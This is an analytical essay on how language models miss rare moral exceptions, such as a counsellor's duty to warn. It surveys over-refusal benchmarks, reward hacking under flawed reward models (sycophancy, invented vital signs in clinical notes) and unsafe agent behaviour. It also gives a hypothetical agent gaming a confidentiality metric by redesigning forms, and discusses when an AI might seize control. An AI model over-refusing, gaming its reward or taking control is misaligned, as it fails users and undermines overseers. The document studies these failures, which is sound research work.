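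The results of *Blind Refusal* contrast sharply with those of Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi's tests, in which models rarely missed exceptions taken from professional codes. One explanation is that these exceptions are part of the codes, so a model that follows them isn't breaking any rule, whereas in *Blind Refusal* the model has only the user's claim that breaking the rule is justified. If this is right, the counsellor's case should be among the easier ones, provided the model connects her notes with the duty to warn.

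### How much the refusals matter

The 75.4 per cent figure includes many responses that aren't flat refusals. A model that sympathised with the user, explained the law and suggested filing a complaint still counted as refusing if it didn't help with the evasion. The researchers chose this standard deliberately, and wrote the requests so that a model had to help or decline. But a user with an unfair landlord may be better off filing a complaint than evading the rule.

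Some requests also called for dangerous knowledge, for example about computer security. An automated check flagged 57.4 per cent of the defeated-rule cases as requests of this kind. The models still refused 59.6 per cent of the remaining cases, so dangerous knowledge explains only some of the refusals.

The cases are synthetic, but two reviewers each accepted 98 per cent of a sample of 200. Their judgements of whether a response had helped also agreed closely with GPT-5.4's. The bigger problem is that every story in the test is true by design. A real assistant hears only one side of a dispute and can't check it, and some people would invent an emergency to get help with something harmful.

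A developer might therefore want an assistant to refuse many requests that are classed as justified in the test. Suppose that helping a dishonest user does three times as much harm as helping an honest one does good. Helping is worthwhile only if more than three-quarters of the people who tell such a story are honest. *Blind Refusal* provides strong evidence that models often decline to help with justified rule-breaking, but it can't show how often models should help when they can't verify a user's story.

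### Refusals of harmless requests

Models also refuse requests that break no rule. According to *Blind Refusal*, XSTest has 250 safe prompts worded like unsafe ones, including one about Harry Potter's criminal history. OR-Bench extends the idea to 80,000 prompts that seem harmful but aren't. Across 32 models, OR-Bench found that safer models tended to refuse more harmless requests, with a rank correlation of 0.89 (1 would mean the two rankings were identical).

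*Blind Refusal* concludes that the trade-off appears to be structural. This could happen if each model estimates how dangerous a request sounds and refuses above some threshold. Lowering the threshold would block more harmful requests but also more harmless ones, and only a better estimate of danger would reduce both kinds of error. But the correlation compares different models, so it doesn't prove that a developer who improves one measure must worsen the other.

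These errors concern the wording of a request more than its morality. A model that refuses a question about Harry Potter's criminal record has learned to treat "criminal history" as a warning sign, and has probably not lost any moral exception. The same reliance on wording could cause the opposite error in the counsellor's case. She asks in calm, professional language for help with a routine task, so her request might fall well below the threshold.

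### Birds fly, penguins don't

Logicians have long studied rules with exceptions through sentences such as "birds fly", which they call generics. From "birds fly" and "Tweety is a bird", we can reasonably infer that Tweety flies. If we then learn that Tweety is a penguin, and that penguins don't fly, we should withdraw that conclusion but keep the general rule. This is called default reasoning. A model that reasons well about the counsellor's notes would likewise keep the rule that counsellors keep confidences, but make an exception for a client who plans a killing.

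Some models can apply a general rule and still allow for an exception when someone tells them about the exception. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Kirkpatrick and Sterken, 2025) tested 28 models, most of them from 2023 and 2024, on 20 patterns of default reasoning, including the penguin case (birds fly, but penguins don't). On the 15 kinds of question with the least disputed answers, Claude 3 Opus was right 96.5 per cent of the time, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Seven models scored close to guessing, and three scored far worse.

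Asking the models to reason step by step often made them less accurate. Among those that had scored above 75 per cent, accuracy fell by 11 percentage points on average. In some of their written reasoning, the models treated an exception as proof that the rule was false, or applied strict logic when the question required only a reasonable inference. Jin and colleagues' questions, however, made InstructGPT more accurate, perhaps because they directed it to specific considerations, including the rule's purpose.

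Many models also seemed to read a general rule as a universal one. "Cats are cute" and "Chuck is a cat" don't strictly imply that Chuck is cute, because some cats may not be. On average, the models answered only 25 per cent of questions like this correctly, but they were right 80 per cent of the time when asked whether the conclusion was a reasonable inference. The right answer to the second kind of question is "yes", so some models may simply have tended to say yes. But a model that reads "keep your clients' secrets" as "keep every secret of every client" would also be mistaking a general rule for a universal one.

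When training text states a rule as a generic, without a word such as "all" or "most", the wording doesn't show how many exceptions to expect. People say that mosquitoes carry malaria, though fewer than 1 per cent do, and "counsellors keep confidences" has the same form. In *Generics are puzzling. Can language models find the missing piece?*, Cilleruelo Calderón, Allaway and colleagues (2024) collected generics from web pages and Reddit comments. They put "all", "most" or "some" in front of each one to see which word made the rest of the sentence easiest for a language model to predict. "All" and "most" each fitted best about 40 per cent of the time, and "some" about 18 per cent.

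Mentioning an exception can also make a model reject the general rule. In *Are LLMs classical or nonmonotonic reasoners?*, Leidinger, van Rooij and Shutova (2024) got seven open models to accept general statements such as "birds fly", then mentioned an exception and asked again. All seven became less likely to accept the general statement, and on a set of abstract examples four of them rejected it every time. They describe this as consistent with human reasoning, but they also say that people keep believing that birds fly after hearing about penguins, which is the opposite of what the models did.

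The models were also easily swayed by other remarks. Mixtral accepted fewer than 10 per cent of the abstract rules after being given a supporting example, and facts about unrelated things made most of the models less likely to accept the rules. These were small models, and the best current ones are probably less easily swayed. Even so, a developer who adds an exception to a system prompt should also check that the assistant still follows the rule in ordinary cases.

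Both studies supplied the exception in the prompt, so they mainly test whether a model can apply an exception it is given. In the counsellor's case, the assistant would have to recall the exception on its own.

### Prohibitions hidden in ordinary requests

Tests of missed prohibitions are much less common. The closest match is *SAGE-Eval* (Chen, Davidson and Lake, 2025), which tests whether models apply well-known safety facts to innocent questions. In one example, a parent is thinking of packing melon balls for a 10-month-old's lunch and asks what else to include. Suggesting more food is normally fine, but melon balls are a choking hazard for small children, so the model should warn the parent first.

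As in the counsellor's request, someone asks for routine help without flagging a detail that makes the routine answer dangerous. The benchmark uses 104 facts from public health, safety and regulatory sources. Models have probably read most of these facts during pretraining, so a model that omits a warning is more likely to have failed to apply the fact than never to have seen it. Asking the model directly whether melon balls are safe for babies would help to distinguish these two explanations.

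*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses these questions alongside harmless ones on the same subjects, which reveal whether a model has merely learned to refuse. It calculates the share of questions about each fact that a model answers with the right warning, then reports a curve

S(τ) = the share of facts for which the model passes at least a fraction τ of the questions.

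If a model warns about melon balls in half of the ways a parent might ask, that fact counts at τ = 0.5 but not at τ = 0.9. Scoring each fact this way is stricter than averaging over all the questions, because the average could be high even if the model never gave the warning for some facts.

Irrelevant text can also make a model permit something it would normally reject. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) added unrelated material to scenarios in which one action clearly follows a moral rule and the other breaks it. Negative material generally made models more likely to break the rule. In a different set of everyday situations, negative material made them more likely to judge an action wrong.

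The models that broke a rule more often after reading something unpleasant must have learned the rule at least partly, because they followed it more often without the distraction. This instability could matter for a counsellor's request, since her notes are full of distressing material irrelevant to it. But the scenarios involve clear, familiar rules, and the models' errors were to make exceptions where none applied, rather than to miss a prohibition.

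*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a broader study unrelated to SAGE-Eval, tested 12 agents (models that carry out tasks by taking actions) in 1,072 automatically generated scenarios. The agents behaved unsafely 47.1 per cent of the time on average, and several did so more than 70 per cent of the time. Problems that develop during a task, such as drifting from the original objective, were especially common.

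Adding a warning reduced unsafe behaviour for most kinds of risk, so when reminded, the agents could respect at least some of the limits they otherwise broke. This again looks more like failing to act on knowledge than lacking it. However, the scenarios were designed to bring out unsafe behaviour and cover many kinds of risk, so 47.1 per cent isn't an estimate of how often agents miss a rare prohibition in normal use.

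### Whether rarity causes the errors

None of these studies varied how often a moral constraint appeared in training. They can show that models miss exceptions, and sometimes that a model knew the relevant fact, but not that rarity caused the miss. A few include comparisons that are relevant to whether it did.

MoralExceptQA allows a comparison between a queueing rule, which is common in ordinary text, and a pool rule, which the researchers invented. Half of the cases for each rule are exceptions, so the scores are roughly comparable. When asked directly, InstructGPT had an F1 of 0.42 on queues and 0.50 on the pool. With the guiding questions, it scored 0.62 on queues and 0.54 on the pool, so unfamiliarity didn't have a consistent effect. But the model was close to guessing in three of these four results, and the pool cases were longer and may have been harder.

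Kirkpatrick and Sterken's test with invented words is more informative. They replaced the names of familiar kinds of thing with words such as "zarpies", which are probably rare in training data. The models' answers followed almost the same pattern in both versions, with an average correlation of 0.95. So models can apply a rule and its exception to unfamiliar kinds of thing if the prompt states both. The test doesn't cover exceptions that a model has to remember from training.

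Farid and colleagues searched OLMo 2's training data for passages that matched the model's moral reasoning word for word. Only about 3 per cent of the text matched, and correct answers matched no more than incorrect ones did, so the model wasn't succeeding by copying. But the search didn't count how often each exception occurs in the data, and a model can learn an exception from many differently worded examples.

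The translations are something like a natural experiment, because models are generally trained on far less Hindi or Arabic than English. The table shows the average scores of all 13 models on MoralExceptQA and on a set of ordinary moral judgements from ETHICS, a larger benchmark.

| Language | Ordinary judgements | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.93 | 0.72 |
| Chinese | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Arabic | 0.74 | 0.37 |
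| Hindi | 0.69 | 0.32 |

As a language becomes less common in training, performance falls more on exceptions than on ordinary cases. At first sight, this is what the hypothesis predicts.

The individual scores cast doubt on the idea that models lose exceptions first when they have little training text in a language. Gemma 4 12B scored 0.12 on the Hindi exceptions, below the 0.22 it would have scored by always answering "permissible". This suggests that it often gave answers the researchers' software couldn't read, or that it swapped the two labels. Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better on the exceptions in Hindi (0.72) and Arabic (0.78) than in English (0.70), but worse on the ordinary judgements in both languages. If scarce training text affected exceptions first, Llama's scores should have fallen more on the exceptions than on the ordinary judgements.

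## What one missed exception can cost

Whatever makes a model miss an exception, the harm depends on how often people meet that exception and what happens when they do. Over many conversations,

expected harm = N × f × e × s,

where N is the number of conversations, f is the share of them in which the exception comes up, e is the model's error rate on it, and s is the average harm per error.

Suppose an assistant has a billion conversations and, in a tenth of them, adds a pointless paragraph that takes ten seconds to read. That wastes a billion seconds, or about 32 years, of people's time. Suppose also that one conversation in a million resembles the counsellor's, that the assistant helps to hide the threat in half of those, and that one in ten of these mistakes leads to the death of someone with 40 years left to live. That comes to 1,000 conversations, 500 mistakes and 50 deaths, or 2,000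 lost years. Under these assumptions, the missed exception does about 60 times as much harm as the pointless paragraph, although the paragraph appears 100,000 times as often as a conversation like the counsellor's. The assistant would have to handle the exception correctly more than 99 per cent of the time for the paragraph to do more harm.

The numbers are invented, and errors in them multiply. If f, e and s were each three times too high, their product would be 27 times too high. In this example, the exception's product would still be larger, but only by a factor of about two.

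The same formula applies to false exceptions. Suppose an update prevents all 50 deaths but causes a needless disclosure in one conversation in 100,000. That is 10,000 needless disclosures, or 200 for each life saved. The update is then worthwhile only if a needless disclosure does less harm than the loss of about ten weeks of life. A disclosure that makes a client lose his job or his marriage could easily do more harm than that.

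A model's blind spot affects everyone who uses the model, which is many more people than one counsellor advises. But a developer who notices the problem can fix it for everyone at once, so the scale of the harm depends on how many conversations take place before the fix.

### Low average error, bad answers

The formula treats the error rate as fixed, but reinforcement learning can raise it by rewarding answers that score highly only because the reward model is wrong about them.

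In a 2025 paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Lukas Fluri and colleagues analysed when this can happen. They measure a reward model's error as the average gap between its scores and the true values on its training data, divided by the range of true values. They measure the trained assistant by its regret, which is 0 if it does as well as possible and 1 if it does as badly as possible. They call training data safe if every reward model with an error of at most ε leads to an assistant with regret below some limit L.

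A reward model can have a low average error and still lead to high regret. Suppose a good reply to the counsellor has a true value of 1 and a bad one has a true value of 0. Of every 1,000 replies to her in the data, 999 are good, and the reward model scores them correctly. The other is bad, a polished legal memo on why she must stay silent, and the reward model scores it 2. The average error is only 0.002. But an assistant that always gives the highest-scoring reply will always give the memo, so its regret is 1.

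A KL penalty prevents this only if it is strong enough. Under the earlier formula for the optimum, the memo's share of replies rises from 0.1 per cent to 0.3 per cent when β = 1, but to 96 per cent when β = 0.1.

Making the memo rarer to begin with also helps surprisingly little. With β = 0.1, a memo that starts at one reply in a thousand becomes the more likely answer once it scores 0.69 above a good reply. If it starts at one in a million, it has to score 1.38 above. Making the memo a thousand times rarer therefore only doubles the lead it needs, but cuts its contribution to the average error by a factor of about 700, which makes a serious scoring mistake easier to miss.

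Fluri and colleagues proved general versions of this. If the data cover every possible answer, a small enough ε guarantees low regret, but the ε their guarantee requires shrinks in proportion to the probability of the rarest case in the data. For a language model, that ε would be impractically small. For any fixed ε, the data are unsafe if the answers from some way of behaving badly make up less than ε of the data in total. If there are at least 1/ε ways of behaving badly that have no answers in common, no dataset is safe. With ε at 1 per cent, a hundred styles of harmful answer (their example is replacing every space with a cat emoji) would be enough, because they can't each make up more than 1 per cent of the data.

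They also proved a version for RLHF with a KL penalty. The data are unsafe if every prompt has at least one bad answer that the reference model is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect real language models to meet this condition because these models assign a tiny probability to nearly every possible answer.

These worst-case results show that a reward model with such a flaw could exist and still have a low average error, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. They also assume that reinforcement learning finds the optimum. A memo that appears once in a million replies might never come up in a real training run. Fluri and colleagues call their results weak evidence that current methods aren't mature enough for high-stakes uses, which seems about right.

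Experiments with imperfect judge models show the same pattern. In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) gave a Qwen model trivia questions and a user's mistaken belief about each answer. The model agreed with the user 3.1 per cent of the time. The researchers then calculated the optimum under a judge instructed to reward agreement, using a penalty weight of β = 0.25, and the error rate rose to 37.7 per cent. It stayed above 33 per cent even after they corrected the judge on 256 answers sampled from the original model, because so few of those answers were wrong.

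That judge's flaw was deliberate, but in their second test it was a side effect of a sensible aim. They trained a small model to write clinical notes from transcripts of medical appointments, with a judge that rewarded complete notes. Complete notes include vital signs, so the judge also liked notes with invented ones. The researchers revised the judge's instructions using eight typical notes, which didn't reveal the problem. After training, the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs had risen from 1.6 to 19.8 per cent. (Another model, not a doctor, identified the inventions.)

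In both tests, the bad answers were rare responses to common prompts. The tests are evidence that optimisation finds rare answers that a judge overrates, but they don't measure how often a judge gets a rare moral situation wrong.

### Errors with no upper limit

In the memo example, a stronger KL penalty would have solved the problem. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, showed that this isn't guaranteed if the reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. They write the reward model's score U as

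U = V + X,

where V is an answer's true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. In that case, they proved, an assistant can get an average score as high as one likes while its KL divergence from the reference model stays as close to zero as one likes, with no improvement in true value.

The assistant can do this by very rarely giving extremely overrated answers. If an answer is overrated by x and the assistant gives it in a fraction 10/x of its replies, its average score rises by 10. This adds a KL divergence of roughly that fraction times the logarithm of how many times more common the answer has become. The table compares a heavy tail with a light one. In the heavy tail, a fraction e^(−√x) of the reference model's answers are overrated by more than x. In the light tail, the fraction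 is e^(−x).

| Size of the error | Share of replies | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.09 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 100,000,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.001 | 10 |

Every row has the same gain of 10 in the average score. The penalty for that gain stays at about 10 with a light tail but shrinks toward zero with a heavy one. In the heavy-tailed case, nearly all the other replies stay the same, so the assistant is no better than before.

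Kwa and colleagues also proved a more hopeful result. If the error is light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value is light-tailed but has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes the true value rise without limit. They tested two open reward models. One gave light-tailed scores to random strings of tokens. The other's scores looked light-tailed on text from a chat model but were harder to classify on random tokens, and a search for inputs it would overrate found only modestly high scores. They also note that training needn't reach the useless solutions even if these exist, and that capping the reward rules them out.

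Light tails don't protect the counsellor, though, because the hopeful result holds only if the error is unrelated to the answer's true value. Kwa and colleagues doubt that this is true in practice. In the memo example, the error never exceeds 2, but only the worst reply has any error.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested how heavy-tailed rewards affect training. Common reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the researchers created heavy tails by raising the scores to powers between 6 and 10. As a small model trained with a KL penalty moved away from its starting point, its score on the altered reward generally kept rising, but its score on a stronger, separate reward model rose at first and then collapsed.

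In a further experiment, the researchers kept the reward model unchanged and trained another model to attack it by searching for sequences of tokens that scored highly, even if they were nonsense. The scores developed a heavier tail during the attack, and the separate reward model's score again rose and then fell. A reward model whose scores look light-tailed on normal text may therefore produce a heavier tail when a system searches for its mistakes.

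A different penalty, based on Rényi divergence, largely prevented the decline in both experiments. It penalizes answers more heavily when they have become many times likelier than before. But the KL penalty was still the most popular in 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, since updated).

### Are values fragile?

Yudkowsky (2009) goes much further in *Value is Fragile*, arguing that a small gap in a powerful AI's values could ruin the whole future. He claims that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless it is shaped by something that has inherited human values in detail. He imagines a mind that shares nearly all our values but lacks our dislike of repetition, so it replays a single perfect experience until the end of time. Another mind wants to feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend, but doesn't care whether it really has. A third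 makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. "A single blow and all value shatters," he writes, though he adds that only some omissions would do this.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, but the machine's objective includes only some of them, and all the attributes compete for limited resources. If the machine reaches an optimum, every attribute missing from its objective falls to its lowest possible level, because above that level the machine can still give up some of it to increase an attribute the objective includes.

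In their example, a company running a recommendation system cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The total value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. The best possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the objective includes only revenue and engagement, those two rise to about 7.1 each. Assuming the other two can't go below zero, they fall to zero and the total is about 14.

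Losing 30 per cent of the value is bad but not a catastrophe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that the loss can be arbitrarily large if the neglected attribute can fall far enough and gains elsewhere can't keep making up for it. Everything can also be lost if the attributes multiply instead of add, because a single zero makes the product zero. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a later essay on how hard it is to reach a nearly ideal future, treats value roughly as a product of many factors. Even without a zero, ten factors at 90 per cent each give only 35 per cent of the maximum. How fragile values are therefore depends partly on whether plenty of one good can make up for the absence of another, which is a moral question.

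An obvious objection is that AI models learn values from a vast amount of human writing, not from a handwritten list that might be missing an item. A model trained on photographs will generate faces with nostrils, even though a person describing a face from memory might forget to mention them. A model that learns values from human writing is similarly unlikely to leave out consciousness or boredom altogether. Its mistakes would probably be smaller and less strange than those in Yudkowsky's examples.

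This is a good objection to the examples, but it doesn't fully answer the argument. An image generator produces typical faces, while a search through all possible images for the one that a face detector scores highest can turn up patterns that nobody would recognise as a face. Learned values might likewise work well for choosing among ordinary options and still fail when a system looks for the most extreme one.

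Whether a system's values are fragile therefore depends on what sort of mistake they contain and on what the system does with them.

The memo example makes this precise. Its reward model had an average error of 0.002 and led to the worst possible result. Now take a reward model whose error is never more than 0.002 on any answer. Let y* be the best answer and ŷ the one that scores highest. Writing r for the true value, r̂ for the score and δ for the largest error,

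r(ŷ) ≥ r̂(ŷ) − δ ≥ r̂(y*) − δ ≥ r(y*) − 2δ.

So the chosen answer is at most 0.004 worse than the best, however hard the system searches. Values are robust to small errors spread evenly over all cases but fragile to large errors in a few. A missed exception is the second kind of error, because the model is right about confidentiality almost everywhere but completely wrong in a narrow set of cases.

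A missed exception would lead to a ruined future only under several further assumptions. One is that the system optimises hard enough for small differences in values to matter. An AI with a slightly odd idea of honesty might behave almost exactly like an honest one in everyday situations and differ only in extreme ones. The well-known story of an AI that turns the world into paperclips doesn't test whether such small differences matter, because wanting paperclips is a large departure from human values.

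The AI also needs enough control that nobody can correct it. If people can keep modifying AI systems as they spread, the outcome depends on whether the corrections keep pace with the systems' growing influence. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a person who regularly updates the machine's objective can similarly gain from its work, even though each version of the objective is incomplete. Even if the target is narrow, that alone doesn't make people unlikely to hit it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few arrangements of metal can fly, yet aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them.

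Fragility also doesn't explain why an AI would take control. If taking over were very easy, an AI might do it for a tiny gain, even if it thought a world run by people would be 99 per cent as good as its ideal. If taking over were risky, fragility would matter more, because an AI with slightly different values might see little value in a future designed for humans and so have less to lose by trying. But an AI could also have short-term goals, or rules about what it may do, that give it reason not to try.

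### Answering questions and searching for plans

An assistant that answers one question at a time can choose only its words, so it can't seek out the exceptions it handles badly. People bring those exceptions to it at whatever rate they occur, so the expected-harm formula describes its failures well. The results about reward errors apply to how developers train it, since reinforcement learning searches among possible answers to each prompt, including the counsellor's. The argument that one gap in an AI's values could ruin the future hardly applies, because although a bad answer can lead to someone's death, other people can still notice the problem and retrain the model.

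A system that generates many plans and carries out the one with the highest score keeps searching after its training ends. Suppose one plan in 10,000 contains a serious flaw that the scorer misses, and that such plans score higher than any sound plan. If the system generates n plans independently, the chance that it picks a flawed one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^n.

This probability is 0.1 per cent for 10 plans, 9.5 per cent for 1,000, 63 per cent for 10,000 and almost 100 per cent for 100,000. A flaw that would be negligible in a system that acts on its first idea can dominate the behaviour of one that searches through many plans.

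That calculation assumes the flawed plans score highest, but they may not. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) used an imperfect evaluator to choose among control programs for simulated bodies. Choosing from 32 candidates instead of 8 raised regret from 0.047 to 0.083 on a walking task, but lowered it from 0.0011 to 0.0001 on a running task. More search helps when the extra candidates include better programs that the evaluator scores highly, and hurts when most of them are programs it overrates.

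A planner can also change which situations arise, so f in the formula is no longer fixed. Imagine an agent that manages records at the counsellor's clinic and gets a higher score for every month without a breach of confidentiality. It could score well by redesigning the intake forms and note templates so that counsellors never write threats down. None of its replies would hide a threat, so a test of its advice on individual cases would find nothing wrong. But the clinic would have fewer written records that could prompt a warning.

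An agent is much less likely to act on its scorer's worst mistake if it considers a few ordinary plans and asks the counsellor before changing how the clinic records threats. It is then more like a person who thinks of three plans and picks the one that seems best, without searching for the plan most likely to fool them.

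## How to measure coverage of rare moral cases

The expected-harm formula needs accurate estimates of how often an exception comes up and how often the model gets it wrong. A developer has to find these by checking whether the training data contains the exception and separately testing whether the trained model handles it correctly.

The answers can differ, since a model may learn an exception from pretraining alone, or fail to learn one that its preference data contains.

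Both kinds of coverage fit one formula. Give each exception i a weight w_i, and let c_i be 1 if the dataset has enough examples of it and 0 if not. The dataset's tail coverage is then

C = Σ w_i c_i / Σ w_i.

For model coverage, c_i is instead the model's recall on exception i. The weights can be frequencies, stakes or their product.

### What catalogues of values leave out

Researchers have built several large collections of values, and some report how evenly their collections cover different values. For *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) took 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, an online forum and an advice column, and had GPT-4o write five answers to each. They linked the answers to ten broad values, such as security, benevolence and tradition. The best-represented value had 3.7 times as many items as the worst-represented one, compared with 9.8 and 18.4 times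 as many in two earlier datasets.

That is a real improvement in balance, but balance is almost no guide to how many exceptions a dataset covers. The counsellor's case, in which a threat overrides a confidence, might count under security or benevolence. A dataset could have 1,000 items on each of the ten values, a perfect ratio of 1, and still have no case like it. If each value has 50 exceptions and the dataset includes two for each value, it covers only 4 per cent of the exceptions even though every value is represented.

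*Value Kaleidoscope* (Sorensen, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) introduces ValuePrism, a dataset of the values, rights and duties that bear on individual situations. The researchers took 31,000 situations that people had typed into a public demonstration of Delphi, a model trained on moral judgements. GPT-4 then listed the considerations for each situation, 218,000 in all, and marked whether each one supports or opposes the action. The researchers used these lists to train Kaleido, a smaller model that does the same for new situations. People preferred the lists from Kaleido's three largest versions to GPT-4's, for both coverage and accuracy.

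Such lists could help in finding exceptions, since a rule might be overridden when there are strong considerations on both sides. But they don't determine which side should prevail. In the counsellor's case, Kaleido would presumably list both a duty of confidentiality and a right to life, and an assistant could mention both and still advise secrecy. The "value coverage" score in *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which measures how many of the relevant values an answer reflects, has the same limit.

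Sorensen and colleagues looked for gaps by asking crowdworkers to add any missing value, right or duty, and got a suggestion only 0.35 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence of completeness, because people find it hard to notice what a list leaves out. They also asked only what was missing from a given situation, not which situations were missing. They had already cut toxic and sexually explicit situations to 5 per cent of the data, which made the rest more varied but may have removed some of the gravest cases.

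In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) built Anthropic's catalogue of values from real conversations. They sampled 700,000 conversations from eight days in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 that called for judgement. Claude then identified 3,307 different values in its own side of those conversations. "Helpfulness" appeared in 23.4 per cent of them, while three-quarters of the values each appeared in less than 0.04 per cent, or fewer than about 120 conversations.

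This is a long tail of value names, though, which don't show whether the model applied the values correctly. For example, if Claude had helped a counsellor hide a threat, the catalogue might have recorded the value as "professionalism".

To protect users' privacy, the researchers also deleted anything that appeared in only one or a few conversations. This is a sensible precaution, but it removes the rarest cases and rules out the standard way of estimating how much a catalogue is missing, which relies on counting the items that appeared exactly once.

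### From rules to matched pairs

A better measurement starts with a list of exceptions. Testers can collect rules from professional codes, statutes, court decisions, incident reports and the developer's own guidelines, then record each rule's exceptions and their sources. They need several sources because each has gaps. For example, professional codes rarely deal with friendships, and courts hear only the disputes people bring to them.

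The next step is to estimate how often each exception comes up and how much harm mistakes about it cause, preferably with different people making each estimate so that a rare case doesn't start to look unimportant. To estimate frequency, testers can count cases in the training data and, separately, in a sample of real conversations, since an exception may be common in one and rare in the other. To estimate harm, they can ask people who know the consequences, such as counsellors and police officers, to rate how bad it is to miss an exception and to apply one wrongly, without telling them how often either occurs.

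For each exception, the testers then write matched pairs of prompts that differ only in the fact that triggers the exception. In one version of the counsellor's notes, the client says he will kill his former wife on Saturday, and in the other he says he will call her. Everything else, including the request for discreet wording, stays the same. If the assistant's advice differs consistently between the two versions over repeated runs, that one fact must be the cause.

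A model might pass by reacting to alarming words, so a third version should keep the word "kill" but remove the threat. The client describes a film in which a man kills his former wife on a Saturday, and confidentiality still holds. Some models would probably fail this version, since most of the models Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi tested became worse at protecting medical secrets when the stakes were high.

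The prompts should also give the model a task, because what a model says about a value is a poor guide to what it does. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) asked models how far they agreed with 56 values in 132 settings, such as health in Nigeria. They separately had the models choose between an action that expressed each value and one that went against it. They scored the match between statements and choices from 0 to 1. GPT-4o mini had the highest overall score, 0.56, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.18.

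A model may answer a general question by saying that protecting a life matters more than keeping a secret, yet still tidy up the counsellor's notes as she asked. Testers can ask the general question after the task to check whether the model can state the exception but didn't apply it.

### Why a model that always makes exceptions must score badly

A model that reveals every secret has an exception recall of 100 per cent, as ALBERT did on MoralExceptQA by permitting everything. Testers therefore have to report recall together with adherence, the share of ordinary cases in which the model keeps the rule. A simple way to combine them is to count a matched pair as passed only if the model gets both the ordinary case and the exception right.

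| Model | Exception recall | Adherence | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps the rule | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Always makes an exception | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Tosses a coin each time | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Responds to the threat, with some errors | 90% | 95% | about 86% |

The plain average of recall and adherence would be 50 per cent for each of the first three models. Counting pairs gives 0 per cent to a model that always gives the same answer, but 25 per cent to one that guesses at random, so a model that scores 25 per cent hasn't necessarily learned anything.

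Matched pairs contain as many exceptions as ordinary cases, but exceptions are far rarer in real use. Even a model that seldom mistakes an ordinary case for an exception can therefore make many needless disclosures for each justified warning. To show that needless disclosures happen in fewer than 1 in 10,000 ordinary conversations, testers would need about 30,000 ordinary cases with no errors. These cases are easy to find because almost all real conversations are ordinary.

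### Recall plotted against frequency

Researchers can test whether rarity in training causes errors by plotting each exception's recall against its training frequency. Lower recall for rarer exceptions would support this hypothesis, provided those exceptions aren't also harder.

Training new models just to measure difficulty is expensive. Testers can get a rougher measure from a finished model by stating the exception in the prompt, for instance that counsellors may warn an identifiable person about a serious threat. Suppose the model applies two exceptions equally well when the prompt states them, but does worse on the rarer one when the prompt leaves them out. Then the gap more likely comes from what the model learned than from the rarer exception being harder to apply.

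Each point on the frequency axis needs many different exceptions, and not just many prompts. Say testers write 300 prompts about exceptions of a certain rarity, but the prompts cover only three exceptions, with 100 prompts each. A model that gets one prompt about an exception wrong will often get the others wrong too. If the correlation between results on the same exception is 0.5, those 300 prompts are worth only

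300 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) ≈ 6

independent ones. The same number of prompts spread over 100 exceptions, three for each, would be worth 150.

### What a clean result is worth

If a model fails with probability p, the chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95 per cent confidence:

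p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a model has no failures in 300 trials, its failure rate is probably below about 1 per cent. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), a paper on certifying AI agents, traces bounds of this kind back to 1934.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) point out in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that a model with no failures in a test may still have a failure rate above zero. They fine-tuned a model to compare secret codes without leaking information through timing. In a typical run of 2,000 attempts, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model failed. That result is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.15 per cent in either one, so they couldn't tell from it whether the fine-tuning had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts to establish that it had.

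All of this assumes that the tests contain the exception. If it comes up in 1 of every 10,000 prompts, a random sample would need about 3 million prompts to yield 300 cases. Testers who write the cases themselves need only 300 prompts, but written cases may be clearer than real ones. As a compromise, testers can use a filter to find possible threats in real conversations and test the model on those. But a filter built on a similar model may miss the same threats that the model misses.

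### Counting harm as well as cases

A model's overall recall depends heavily on the weights. The table gives invented figures for three exceptions to a counsellor's duty of confidentiality.

| Exception | Cases per million conversations | Harm if missed | Model's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A colleague covering an absence needs the notes | 1,000 | 1 | 95% |
| A court orders the counsellor to hand over the notes | 100 | 10 | 90% |
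| A client plans a killing | 1 | 10,000 | 20% |

The model's recall is 94 per cent when the exceptions are weighted only by frequency, 68 per cent when all three count equally, and 32 per cent when they are weighted by frequency times harm. The last figure, severity-weighted recall, is the share of preventable harm that the model prevents. It is the closest of the three to what a developer should care about, but it is only as accurate as the harm ratings. If the raters had put the killing at 1,000 instead of 10,000, severity-weighted recall would have been 68 per cent. A developer should therefore report it for a range of plausible ratings.

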